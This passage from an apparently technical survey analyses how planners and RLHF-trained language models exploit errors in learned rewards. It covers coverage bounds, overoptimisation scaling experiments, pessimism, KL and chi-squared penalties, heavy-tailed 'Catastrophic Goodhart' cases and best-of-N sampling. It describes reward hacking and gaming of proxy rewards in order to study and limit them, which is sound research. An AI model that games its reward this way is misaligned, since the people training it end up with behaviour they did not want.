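The first sum is the average amount by which R̂ underestimates the reward of the pairs that the best policy visits. The second is the average amount by which it overestimates the reward of the pairs that the chosen policy visits. Neither average can exceed the uniform error ε, so this inequality implies the bound of 2ε/(1−γ) and is often much tighter than that bound.

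When the workshop starts in the sound state, the first sum is 0 because R̂ is correct for gentle runs. The second sum is R̂'s average overestimate under the hard-running policy, 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, so the bound is 22, while the actual loss is 11. The uniform error gave a bound of 80, and the best combination of rescaling and shaping gave 22.8.

R̂ also overrates running a worn machine by 2, but neither policy does this, so the error has no effect. It would stay harmless up to 4.9. Above that, the owner would stop repairing worn machines, spend 82 per cent of the discounted time running them, and lose 36 instead of 11. An error at an unvisited state-action pair is harmless only while it is too small to make the planner choose that pair. Identifying the harmless errors therefore requires knowing which policy the planner will choose, and that choice depends on the errors.

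Planning favours overrated actions even when the errors are pure noise. Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, where each score is the true reward plus an independent error. If rewards and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score is about 3.5 on average. Half of that is error, so the chosen answer is overrated by about 1.8, even though the errors average zero across all 100 answers. Its true reward is also about 1.8, while the best answer has a true reward of about 2.5, so the loss is about 0.7.

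### Coverage ratios

An average error measured on data says little about these two sums unless the data resemble what the two policies do. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data at each pair, and let e₁ be the average absolute error under μ. The coverage ratio of a policy, C(π), is the largest value of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. A ratio of 10 means that the policy visits some pair ten times as often as the data do, and no pair more than that. The policy's average error is then at most C(π)e₁, and the inequality becomes

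loss ≤ (C(π⋆) + C(π̂)) × e₁/(1−γ).

In the owner's records, e₁ is 0.20. Gentle runs make up 90 per cent of the records and all of the gentle policy's occupancy, so the gentle policy's ratio is 1/0.90, or about 1.1. The hard-running policy's ratio is 0.55/0.04 = 13.75. The bound is therefore about 30.

Methods that fit rewards by least squares control the squared error instead. Let e₂ be the root-mean-square error under μ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

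Σ d^π |R − R̂| = Σ μ (d^π/μ) |R − R̂| ≤ √(Σ μ (d^π/μ)²) × e₂ ≤ √C(π) × e₂,

and therefore

loss ≤ (√C(π⋆) + √C(π̂)) × e₂/(1−γ).

For the workshop, this bound is 40. Despite its square roots, it is not always the tighter one, because a few large errors raise e₂ much more than e₁.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, trace this kind of amplification to Rémi Munos's 2003 work on approximate dynamic programming and to papers by Farahmand and colleagues (2010) and Chen and Jiang (2019). Those papers concern errors in value functions, where the data may have to cover the states that whole sequences of policies reach. When the reward is wrong but fixed, the data only have to cover the states reached by two policies, the one that is optimal for the true reward and the one that is optimal for the wrong reward.

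One of those two is unknown until the planner has finished, so a guarantee given in advance must use the largest ratio of any policy the planner might choose. In the workshop, the policy with the largest ratio runs the machine hard and never repairs it. Its ratio is 0.82/0.02, or about 41. The advance bound is 84, slightly worse than the bound of 80 from the uniform error.

If a policy visits a pair that the data omit, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) excludes this case by assumption. It bounds the gap between a language model's average learned reward and its average true reward, using the reward model's error on its training data and a coefficient that measures how far the language model has moved away from those data.

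The ratio can be large even when the data cover all pairs equally. With a million pairs, a policy that stays at one of them has a ratio of a million. A reward that is wrong by 1 at that pair and exact elsewhere has an average error of only one millionth.

### A rare action that looks good

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions in a single state, with γ = 0.99. The best action has a true reward of 0.9. Another action has a true reward of 0, but R̂ gives it a reward of 1. This second action makes up only 0.01 per cent of the data, and R̂ is exact for all other actions.

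The average error e₁ is 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001. The rare action is best under R̂, so the optimal policy for R̂ takes it at every step and earns 0. Always taking the truly best action earns 0.9/(1−0.99) = 90, so the loss is 90. Mistaking the average error for the uniform error would give a bound on the loss of only 2 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.02.

The coverage ratio accounts for the difference. The chosen policy always takes the rare action, which makes up 0.01 per cent of the data, so its ratio is 10,000. R̂ therefore overrates the policy's actions by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 on average. It doesn't underrate the best action, so the occupancy inequality gives a bound of 1 × 100 = 100. This exceeds the actual loss by (1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10, the margin by which R̂ rates the rare action above the best one. The squared version gives the same bound, since e₂ is 0.01 and the square root of the ratio is 100.

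Testing the reward on fresh data from the same source is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a test set of 1,000 entries has a 90 per cent chance of not containing the rare action. Running the chosen policy for a single step and measuring the true reward would reveal it.

If R̂ assigned the rare action a reward of 0.89 instead of 1, the average error would fall only from 0.0001 to 0.000089, but the agent would choose the best action and lose no value.

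### A better fit with a worse choice

Reducing the reward's average error can make the choice worse. Lee and colleagues prove this for a single decision (γ = 0), where a learner learns from a fixed dataset of prompts, answers and numerical rewards.

In their example there are two equally common prompts, which we can call easy and hard, and two styles of answer, plain and ornate. Plain answers are better by 0.125 for both prompts:

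| Prompt | Plain answer | Ornate answer | Share of plain answers in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.875 | 0.75 | 25% |
| hard | 0.125 | 0 | 75% |

The learner must choose between two candidate rewards, neither of which depends on the prompt. Candidate A assigns 0.125 to plain answers and 0 to ornate ones. It has the right difference between the styles but a mean squared error of 0.28. Candidate B assigns 0.3125 to plain answers and 0.5625 to ornate ones, which are the average rewards of the two styles in the data. The ornate average is higher only because most of the ornate answers responded to the easy prompt. Candidate B's mean squared error is 0.11, so least squares selects it once there are enough data. But a policy that optimises candidate B gives ornate answers to both prompts and loses 0.125 in true reward on each.

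A learner that fits the differences between answers to the same prompt avoids this mistake, because whatever makes a prompt easy cancels out. Lee and colleagues compared this method with fitting the rewards themselves on 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 answers each from a small language model, using the scores of three existing reward models in turn as the true reward. Both methods fitted linear functions to the language model's internal representations of the answers. With 512 scored answers per training prompt, fitting differences reduced the loss on new prompts by between 9.7 and 24 per cent. But fitting the rewards themselves gave smaller losses in a synthetic test where prompts did not differ in how easy they were.

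### A limit for every learner

Lee and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no learner can do better than the coverage bound.

Their learner has n observed rewards between 0 and B and a class of 2^d candidate reward functions. The best candidate has a root-mean-square error of e₂ on the data distribution, and C limits the coverage ratios of the policies that matter. They measure coverage by averaging over prompts rather than taking the largest ratio, but the two agree in their construction. For n ≥ Cd and √C × e₂ up to about 0.18B, they prove that for every learner there is a true reward that makes its expected loss at least

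(1/48) × (√C × e₂ + B√(Cd/n)).

The learner may use any method and choose any policy, including one that is not optimal for any of the candidates.

The construction again uses two actions, and the second appears in only a fraction 1/C of the data. For half of the data, all candidates rate the two actions as equal, but the second is actually better or worse by √(2C) × e₂, with the sign varying from prompt to prompt. This difference can be much larger than e₂ because it affects so few of the data. With so many prompts, the learner sees too few rewards for each one to work out the sign. It can do little better than guess, and each wrong guess lowers its reward by the full difference.

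The second term in the bound remains even if one candidate is exactly right. An action that makes up 1/C of the data has only about n/C observed rewards, so estimating its reward as accurately as a common action's takes about C times as much data.

The factor of 1/48 makes the guaranteed loss small. With C = 100, B = 1 and e₂ = 0.01, the first term is about 0.002, while the upper bound of 2√C × e₂ for a single decision is 0.2, about 100 times larger. The theorem shows that the loss can grow in proportion to √C × e₂, so no method can remove the dependence on coverage in every problem.

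This result is consistent with the theorem for uniformly accurate rewards. The best candidate in the construction has a uniform error of √(2C) × e₂, so the lower bound is of the same order as the uniform error. The coverage ratio matters only because it determines how large the uniform error can be when the average error is small.

### The rise and fall of the true score

A worst-case theorem does not show how often planners exploit such errors in practice. The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring human preferences precisely enough would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels. The proxies had between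 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score at first rose with the proxy score, but then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original ones. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the original one. The coverage ratio is the largest value of this ratio. For best-of-n sampling, the coverage ratio is at most n and the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000.

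With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off, and both depend on the method. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

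Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Random errors alone do not easily explain the fall. In the example with 100 answers, half of any increase in the score is on average an increase in true reward, so choosing an answer with a higher score always raises the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for normally distributed rewards with noise that is either normal or tightly bounded. They attribute the fall mainly to errors outside the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy rewards length, and optimisation then produces answers so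 long that extra length no longer helps.

### What a gold model can measure

Gao and colleagues shifted every score so that the original language model averaged zero. The gap between the proxy and gold scores is then the average amount by which the proxy overrates the optimised policy's answers, which is the second sum in the occupancy inequality. The uniform error of the shifted proxy is at least as large as this gap, but the gap gives no upper limit on it, because the proxy may make worse errors on answers that the policy does not yet produce.

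The experiments also don't measure the value loss, because nobody knows which answers the gold model would rate highest. They show how much the policy improved on its starting point and whether further optimisation made it better or worse.

The gold model is itself a learned reward with its own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and that the results may not carry over to human judges, for instance because the errors of different reward models may be correlated. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident-sounding answers, the gap between their scores will not reveal this shared error. The gold model may also misjudge unusual answers that the optimised policy produces, so a falling gold score does not prove that people would like the answers less.

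### More comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale to see how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

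For the smallest proxy, the peak gain rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

A simple model leads to the same formula. Suppose the true rewards of all answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and an average of 2pM of them are relevant to a new prompt, if each answer is relevant with probability p. The data carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The expected maximum of N such rewards is at most σ√(2 log N). Limiting the KL divergence from the original policy to K gives a second bound, σ√(2K). Together,

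average gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

On this account, K should grow in step with log M, so a thousand times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 7.

The experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the formula √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation, though the results for the larger proxies favoured √(log M). The simple model also assumes that the reward of one answer gives no information about the reward of another, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise across answers. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n sampling with an idealised form of reinforcement learning. They left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

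### Retraining the reward as the policy changes

If errors grow because the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, the reward model should become less accurate during policy training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked this in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a known true reward. They trained a very small neural network as the reward model, using comparisons of actions from the initial policy. It ranked actions from that policy well but quickly became less accurate on actions from later policies. The true reward first rose and then fell.

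Even unlimited data from the initial policy would not solve this problem. A network that cannot represent the true reward exactly must make errors somewhere, and training places them where the data are sparse. The best fit for the initial policy's actions therefore differs from the best fit for a later policy's.

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy was more likely to produce. In the toy problem, three rounds of this produced a policy close to the optimal one. They also tested the method on summarisation, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. A 1-billion-parameter language model beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 73.6 per cent with two rounds of reweighting. The advantage remained when GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial language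 model, labelled the data and judged the results.

The reweighting may explain only a small part of this gain. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01. Their method also changed the penalty for moving away from the original policy, measuring distance from the latest policy instead. In a test with a single random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent.

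Fresh labels address the problem more directly, because they bring the coverage ratio of the current policy back to about 1. Gao and colleagues predicted that if the policy covered the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula for reinforcement learning would gain a term βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, but the fourth adds only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

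Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a language model of 410 million and smaller proxies. In each round, they had the current policy answer 1,000 instructions twice, had the gold model label the pairs, trained a new proxy and optimised the policy against it. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

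The proxies came closer to the gold model each round, and the gap between rising proxy scores and gold scores tended to shrink. For most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, broadly in line with the formula. Training each proxy on the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. This also fits the occupancy inequality, since a proxy trained without the older data may start to overrate answers that an earlier round had ruled out. Wolf and colleagues found that some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

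### A reward that stayed accurate

Optimisation does not always open a gap between the reward used in training and the true reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on questions that have an answer key, using another model's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. It kept the key out of the reward and used it only to check all 25,600 answers from each training run, so the true reward was not another model's opinion.

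Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. The second sum in the occupancy inequality was therefore slightly negative throughout, and any loss had to come from the reward underrating better policies, which the experiment did not measure. A small uniform error could explain this result, but the run was also so short that the policy may not have reached any badly overrated answers. In 57 per cent of the groups of eight answers used for training, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so the rewards in those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

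### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

A learned reward can also seem accurate because the policy trained alongside it never visits the states where the reward is wrong. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch. They used a known formula as the true reward, both to generate the comparisons and to score the results, so errors in a gold model could not affect the outcome.

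One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of short clips of a policy that was training on the learned reward at the same time. McKinney and colleagues varied how long this policy trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

Longer training made the first policy better but the new policies worse. With 8 million training steps, most of the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had too few examples of the transition from bad to good running to guide a new policy. The data covered the first policy's behaviour well, but not the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with.

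McKinney and colleagues could see the errors directly in a gridworld with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy spent most of its time in that room, so the data contained little about the outer room, and the learned reward was sometimes high for states in the outer room. They computed the new policies directly from the learned reward instead of training them, so poor policy training cannot explain the results. Some of these policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five separately trained networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one, apparently because different networks rarely overestimated the same states.

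In a smaller gridworld, however, training the first policy for longer did not harm the new ones, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one in EPIC distance. McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks are simple and that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test with flawed rewards that had been corrected using feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, the new policy got worse when trained for many more steps than the correction process had used. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the correction process.

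## Guarantees that do not need uniform accuracy

A bound based on average error depends on how well the data cover the policy the planner chooses. So far, that has always been the optimal policy for R̂. A planner with some information about where or how R̂ may be wrong can choose a different policy, and some of the resulting guarantees hold even when the uniform error is large.

### Planning for the worst reward

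A cautious planner that maximises worst-case value over all rewards within ε of R̂ would still choose π̂. For any policy, the worst such reward is R̂ − ε at every state-action pair, so the policy's worst-case value is its value under R̂ minus ε/(1−γ). Every policy loses this same amount, so their ranking does not change.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, work out the worst reward for other sets. Suppose the planner assumes only that the sum of the squared errors over all pairs is at most α². The worst reward then takes most from the pairs that the policy visits most, and the worst-case value is

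V̂^π − (α/(1−γ)) × √(Σ d^π(s, a)²).

The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their time over many state-action pairs. An entropy bonus similarly favours policies that spread their choices over many actions. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that planning against an uncertain reward is equivalent to ordinary planning with a regularisation term.

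But a policy can spread its visits over several pairs without avoiding the ones with errors. In the workshop the squared errors add up to 20, so α is 4.47. From the sound state, the penalty is 44.7 for gentle running, which uses a single pair, and 31.8 for hard running, which alternates between two. The penalty therefore increases hard running's lead over gentle running from 11 to 24. With this α, the planner would prefer hard running even if R̂ were exactly right.

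Caution helps only if R̂ is known to be less reliable for some state-action pairs than for others. Each pair can then have its own error limit b(s, a), and its worst possible reward is R̂(s, a) − b(s, a). Gadot and colleagues warn that setting these limits separately can make planning too cautious, because it allows every reward to be at its worst at the same time.

### Subtracting a local error width

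Suppose R̂ is within b(s, a) of R at every state-action pair, where the width b can vary between pairs. Let π̃ be an optimal policy for R̂ − b. This approach is called pessimism.

Since R̂ − b never exceeds R, the true value of π̃ is at least its value under R̂ − b. That value is at least the value of π⋆ under R̂ − b, because π̃ is optimal for this reward. And R̂ − b is at most 2b below R, so

loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × Σ d^π⋆(s, a) b(s, a).

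The bound depends on the widths only at the state-action pairs the best policy visits. Overestimated rewards at other pairs no longer affect the bound, however large the errors, as long as b covers them.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version for runs of fixed length that also allows for errors in the transitions. They attribute the usual failure to the same data determining both the errors and the policy. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.5, which the learner has estimated accurately from plenty of data. Another has a true reward of 0, but the learner has tried it only once, with noise of standard deviation 1. The worse action looks better 31 per cent of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate reduces this to less than 1 per cent.

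In the workshop, suppose the owner's records cover 1,000 days and R̂ contains the average earnings. Hoeffding's inequality, with the earlier range of 20 units and 95 per cent confidence for all four pairs together, gives these widths:

| State and action | Days on record | R̂ | Width b | R̂ − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound, run gently | 900 | 11 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| sound, run hard | 40 | 22 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
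| worn, repair | 40 | 0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| worn, run as it is | 20 | 7 | 7.1 | −0.1 |

Under R̂ − b, running the machine gently from the sound state is worth 99 and running it hard is worth 71, so the owner runs it gently and loses no value. The bound on the loss is 21, compared with 80 from the uniform error.

Pessimism works here because the records consist mostly of the best policy's behaviour. If they contained only 20 gentle runs, the width for gentle running would be 7.1 and the bound would be 142, more than the largest possible loss from the sound state, about 36. Jin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, no method can avoid this dependence on how well the data cover the best policy.

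The method also needs a width b that bounds the reward error at every state-action pair, even where the learned reward is inaccurate. Statistics can supply b for a tabular or linear reward. A neural network might have narrow bumps between the samples, so a width guaranteed to be valid would have to cover their height. The width also usually measures only random error, not the mistakes that raters share.

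### Minimising the worst loss

Even if ε is all we know about the reward error, choosing a policy to minimise worst-case loss can improve on π̂. In the earlier example with two actions and R̂ = 0 for both, always taking one action has a worst-case loss of 2ε per step, and tossing a coin at every step halves this to ε. Maximising worst-case value would not favour the coin toss, because both policies have a worst-case value of −ε per step.

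The same idea works without a tie. Suppose R̂ rates the first action higher by g, where g is less than 2ε, and the planner takes it with probability p. The first action may truly be better by as much as 2ε + g, which makes the expected loss (1−p)(2ε + g). Or the second may be better by as much as 2ε − g, which makes it p(2ε − g). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = (2ε + g)/(4ε), and the loss per step is then at most

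ε − g²/(4ε).

Always taking the first action can lose 2ε − g. For g = ε, randomising lowers the worst loss from ε to 0.75ε.

The advantage nearly disappears when there are many actions. If R̂ gives m actions the same reward, the best policy chooses among them uniformly at random, and its worst-case loss is 2ε(1 − 1/m). For 100 actions, this is 1.98ε.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give a method for finding the minimax regret policy, which is the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The method works for any set of possible rewards described by linear constraints. Their algorithm keeps a list of possible rewards, each with its optimal policy. It finds the policy that does best against the list, searches for the reward under which this policy loses most, and adds that reward to the list. It stops when the search finds no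 reward under which the policy loses more than it does under the rewards already listed.

For the workshop with ε = 4, starting from the sound state, minimax regret gives a randomised policy that loses at most 43 under any reward within 4 of R̂, whereas hard running could lose 69. Under the true reward, the randomised policy loses 8.4 and hard running loses 11.

Regan and Boutilier found that the list usually stayed short, but each search took a lot of computation. The search is a mixed-integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. Ordinary dynamic programming seems unsuitable, because it would let an adversary choose a different reward at each step. They also tried a faster approximation, which gives only a lower bound on the worst loss.

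They mainly wanted to decide what to ask people. Their algorithm picks a reward that matters for the worst-case loss and asks the user whether it is above some number. Each answer narrows the range of values that reward could have. The user can stop once the worst-case loss is small enough, often while many rewards are still quite uncertain.

### Staying near the data

When the planner knows only the root-mean-square error e₂ under the data distribution μ, it can limit how far its policy departs from the data. Define

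K(π) = Σ d^π(s, a)²/μ(s, a),

which is the average of the ratio d^π/μ under the policy itself and never exceeds the coverage ratio. K(π) − 1 is called the χ² divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for coverage ratios also shows that the policy's average error is at most √K(π) × e₂.

If the planner considers only policies with K(π) ≤ k and picks the best of them under R̂, comparing two policies as in the basic theorem gives

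loss ≤ 2√k × e₂/(1−γ),

where the loss is relative to the best policy within the limit.

In the workshop, K is 1.1 for gentle running and 12.6 for hard running. With k = 1.2, the owner can give the hard-running policy a weight of at most about 0.2. The loss is then 2.1 instead of 11, and the bound is 18.6.

A fixed limit may exclude the best policy. A penalty avoids this problem. For a single decision (γ = 0), suppose the planner maximises the average of R̂ minus (β/2)K(π), and let π be the policy it finds. Then

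loss ≤ √K(π⋆) × e₂ + (β/2)(K(π⋆) − K(π)) + √K(π) × e₂.

The last term is at most (β/2)K(π) + e₂²/(2β), because the difference between the two is half a square. K(π) therefore cancels, which leaves

loss ≤ √K(π⋆) × e₂ + βK(π⋆)/2 + e₂²/(2β).

Setting β = e₂/√K(π⋆) makes this bound 2√K(π⋆) × e₂. The data now have to cover only the best policy, as with pessimism, but the planner needs no local widths. With discounting, the same argument gives a bound larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

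*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for choosing a language model's answer, and shows that no method can guarantee a loss below ¼√K(π⋆) × e₂ in the worst case. The penalty's bound is therefore within a factor of eight of the best possible. Choosing β requires a rough estimate of e₂ and K(π⋆), but a β ten times too large or too small only triples the bound.

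### KL limits and heavy-tailed errors

Developers of language models usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence instead. It uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it increases much less when a rare answer becomes thousands of times more likely.

Suppose R̂ is exact except on one answer in a million, which it overrates by 1, so that e₂ is 0.001. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the data can produce these overrated answers 9.5 per cent of the time. The average error of R̂ on the policy's answers is then 95 times e₂, and this factor grows without limit as the overrated answers become rarer. If K(π) is at most k, the factor never exceeds √k. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that a KL penalty, however strong, can fail to achieve the bound that the χ² penalty gives.

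If errors have no upper limit, even a tiny KL divergence may permit a very large average error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed error distributions, in which the probability q of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. A policy can raise that probability from q to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average error. The KL divergence is then at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), which shrinks to zero as t increases because log(1/q) grows more slowly than t.

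For example, suppose R̂ overrates an answer from the original policy by more than t with probability 1/t². Then one answer in a trillion is overrated by more than a million. A new policy that produces such answers once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average learned reward by about 20, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.00015. If true rewards are moderate, its average true reward is hardly better than the original's.

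Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but acknowledge that whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds. They also show that a KL limit keeps the average reward finite when the distribution is light-tailed.

Bounded errors avoid this problem because moving a small share of the probability can change their average only slightly. If the errors lie in an interval of length w, moving a share p changes the average by at most pw, and Pinsker's inequality limits p to √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.00015 can therefore change the average error by at most 0.9 per cent of w. Once the KL divergence reaches 2, the bound is no longer useful because it is at least w, and the average could never change by more than w anyway. Picking the best of 1,000 samples can take the KL divergence to 5.9. Clipping R̂ alone does not bound the errors if the true reward contains something like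 the crash penalty of a million.

Weakening the KL penalty helps when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward then grows without limit if the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. They doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers breaks this assumption if length also affects quality.

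To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a language model were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the result may not hold for other reward models.

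### Picking the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling limits the departure from the data automatically, since its coverage ratio is at most N. Its average error is therefore at most √N × e₂, where e₂ refers to answers from the original model. But a small N may produce no good answer to choose from. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms,

loss ≤ K(π⋆)/N + √N × e₂.

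The table evaluates this formula for K(π⋆) = 10 and e₂ = 0.001, leaving out the constants and logarithms.

| Samples N | Too few good answers | Errors in R̂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 464 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the best choice of N, the bound is proportional to e₂^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues give examples in which best-of-N can do no better. With the χ² penalty, the bound is proportional to e₂, which is 0.003 here, again ignoring constants. Best-of-N matches this rate when the largest ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the original model's, and not just the average ratio, is small.

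Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the χ² penalty without retraining the model. It samples answers, rejects any whose learned reward is below a threshold, and accepts each of the others with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the threshold. The penalty β determines how selective the method is, and N only has to be large enough for the sampling to work, so drawing more samples cannot push the loss above the bound. The method needs on the order of 1/β samples, whereas simulating a KL penalty in the same way can take a number exponential in 1/β.

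They compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions, with 8,192 samples per question and four reward models. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single sample, while their method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and their method raised it by 12.4 per cent.

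Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favoured the new method, because its reported results used the best β for each task, while best-of-N used a fixed N. The researchers expected only a small advantage on these tasks, because when answers are simply right or wrong, the largest and average ratios are equal for the policy that chooses evenly among the correct answers.

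### Coverage in preference learning

These bounds take e₂ as given. Other results start from the comparisons and show how the error shrinks as data accumulate. For a single decision, Lee and colleagues need to control the error only after subtracting its average for each prompt, because errors shared by all answers to a prompt cancel out. They convert this smaller error into loss bounds for greedy and pessimistic planners.

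*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a coverage coefficient that compares errors instead of taking a ratio of probabilities. The coefficient is the smallest C for which every candidate reward's mean squared error on the target policy's answers is at most C times its mean squared error on the data. C can be finite even if the data omit some answers, as long as the candidate rewards link those answers to answers in the data, as linear rewards do.

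The paper assumes that people are more likely to prefer answers to which a target language model gives a higher probability, so the target can be learned from their preferences. If the candidate models include the target and their log-probabilities are suitably bounded, the KL divergence between the target and the learned model is at most proportional to C/n for n comparisons. For true rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality then implies that the learned model's loss relative to the target is at most proportional to √(C/n). The target itself may still earn a low reward, because the bound only compares the learned model with it.

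Identifying the best answer can be much easier than learning a whole distribution. Kang also studies a learner that collects new comparisons in every round. Under the margin assumption described earlier, the total expected loss from choosing the top-ranked answer stays bounded however many rounds there are.

### Stopping early

A planner can also limit the damage by not optimising R̂ fully. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule from the shape of the set of possible occupancies. It measures the error in R̂ as the angle θ between R and R̂, after projecting both onto the directions in which occupancies can vary. Rescaling and potential shaping do not affect this angle.

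Suppose a planner starts at a random policy inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises R̂ fastest. At first it moves straight along R̂, and R rises too if θ is less than 90°. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face. Let φ be the angle between its new direction and R̂. The angle between this direction and R can be as large as φ + θ, so R is certain to keep rising only if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently

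cos φ > sin θ.

Given θ, the planner can check this condition, because cos φ is the gain in R̂ per unit of distance divided by the length of the projected R̂. φ grows each time the path turns. The rule is to stop as soon as the condition fails. This gives the policy on the path with the highest worst-case value over all rewards of a given length within the angle θ.

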